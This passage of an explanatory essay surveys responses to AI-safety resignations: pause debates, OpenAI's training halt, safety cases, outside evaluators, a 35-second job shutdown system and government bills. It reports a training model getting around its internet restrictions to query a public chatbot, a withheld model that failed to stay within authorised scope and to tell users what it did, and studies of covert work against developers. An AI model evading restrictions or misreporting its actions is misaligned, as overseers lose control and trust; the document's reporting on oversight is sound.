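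The inspectors would need something definite to check. If an agreement limited only large training runs, companies could keep improving their algorithms and buying chips, and capabilities might jump when the agreement ended. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Lawfare also notes that a detailed agreement between competitors about when to release products might violate American antitrust law. This is a practical reason to involve the government, besides the need for a neutral party to check compliance.

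### Objections to slowing down

Pachocki thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them for defence. AI agents will be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and he saw a "narrow window" in which to use the best available models to protect critical systems. Later, defenders may need powerful AI to stop rogue agents in real time or to counter engineered pathogens.

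He also warned against using this as "an excuse for recklessness". A defensive model has to be aligned, or it may become another attacker. A company can also use its existing models to secure the electricity grid while it delays training the next one. The objection is stronger against a long slowdown that applies only to careful companies, because attackers could eventually get models as good as the defenders'.

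On the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause". Axios reported that he also said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. This is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that binds both countries. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts have suggested an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides. It might be harder to verify than a nuclear one, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than software improvements.

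Bessent also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to use it. If Christiano is right, people would permanently lose control of it without better alignment, including whoever built it first.

A slowdown might also fail if someone stole a model's weights, because other people could keep improving the model whatever its developer did. But this seems more like a reason to train slowly until security is better, since thieves can't steal a model that hasn't been trained. The risk of theft is a good objection to training a powerful model and only delaying its release.

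### The complaint that Coxon gave the public nothing to do

Forlini reports that a friend, an arts and culture reporter, asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". She found no answer in Coxon's thread. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and thought fear without specifics would lead to "terrible policy".

Coxon urged other researchers, rather than the public, to "call for different conditions". Researchers have far more influence over a training run than an arts reporter does. The public could still press legislators, as other people on social media suggested, but without a bill to support, they would struggle to know what to ask for. Forlini herself thought Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

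David Robinson was much more specific when he resigned from OpenAI in October. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, and had overseen safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay that thezvi quotes, he wrote that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to use that kind of expertise. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wanted it before the companies built significantly more capable systems.

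### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed down again soon after the warnings, but in response to another incident. On 20 September a research model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a model monitoring the training detected this. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

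This was the kind of voluntary slowdown Pachocki had hoped for, and unlike a delayed release, it stopped development. But 11 days, though long enough to repair a faulty network, is far too short to make much progress on alignment.

On 28 September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The public therefore waited several weeks longer for a new model,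 while development continued apart from the pause.

The safety cases may turn out to matter more. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It linked to Pachocki's essay to explain why, so his warning and this measure are part of the same plan. It also admitted that full safety cases, like those used in aviation, were still an "aspirational north star".

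*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every OpenAI research job involving agents needed an approved safety case. A central system can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and if that system fails, all the jobs stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that models must pass one review before staff can use them and another before release.

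These rules do constrain training and internal use, where Christiano argues much of the danger lies. But OpenAI wrote them, no other company has to follow them, and OpenAI presumably approves its own safety cases. Pachocki had asked for mandatory standards enforced by outsiders.

Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman responded on 12 September by making the same promise for OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

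This is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

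Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That could be a step towards the shared standards Christiano and Pachocki wanted, but no company had agreed to a common pace.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee can halt releases in practice as well as on paper. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay and met no pushback.

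It is much less clear whether the committee could stop a training run or keep staff from using a model. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give the committee oversight of safety practices in development and deployment, and the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security". On a broad reading, that would include training, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets the phrase.

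OpenAI's own policies don't settle the matter. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, executives approve or reject the recommended safeguards and the committee "provides oversight". The framework also requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, covers internal use only "in some cases".

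The members are also part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. It also complained that OpenAI hadn't yet appointed a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, which its agreements required it to do by late October. Christiano's appointment appears to have met that requirement, so OpenAI already had a reason to appoint someone like him before any thread went viral.

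### What governments did

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, gave the clearest political response to Coxon. According to SiliconANGLE, he was among the lawmakers who reacted to the resignation, and he announced that he would "soon" introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. He and Representative Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence shortly afterwards. The thread probably helped him make the case for the bill, but if the bill was nearly ready, he must already have had the idea. The proposal goes further than the temporary ban Coxon had mentioned.

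President Trump had called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". But on 29 September he and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the title does not mean the accord is specifically about superintelligence.

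Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. OpenAI said its four assessors also supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord comes close to the outside checks that Pachocki wanted, but it isn't mandatory and, judging by its published deadlines, doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

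International coordination had made less progress. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so the agreement can't do much about the race.

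California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit is based on the company's conduct, and ITPro's account does not connect it to the September warnings.

Three other proposals in Congress would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None was law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, but they could still train it and use it themselves without approval.

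The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to what the researchers asked for. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.
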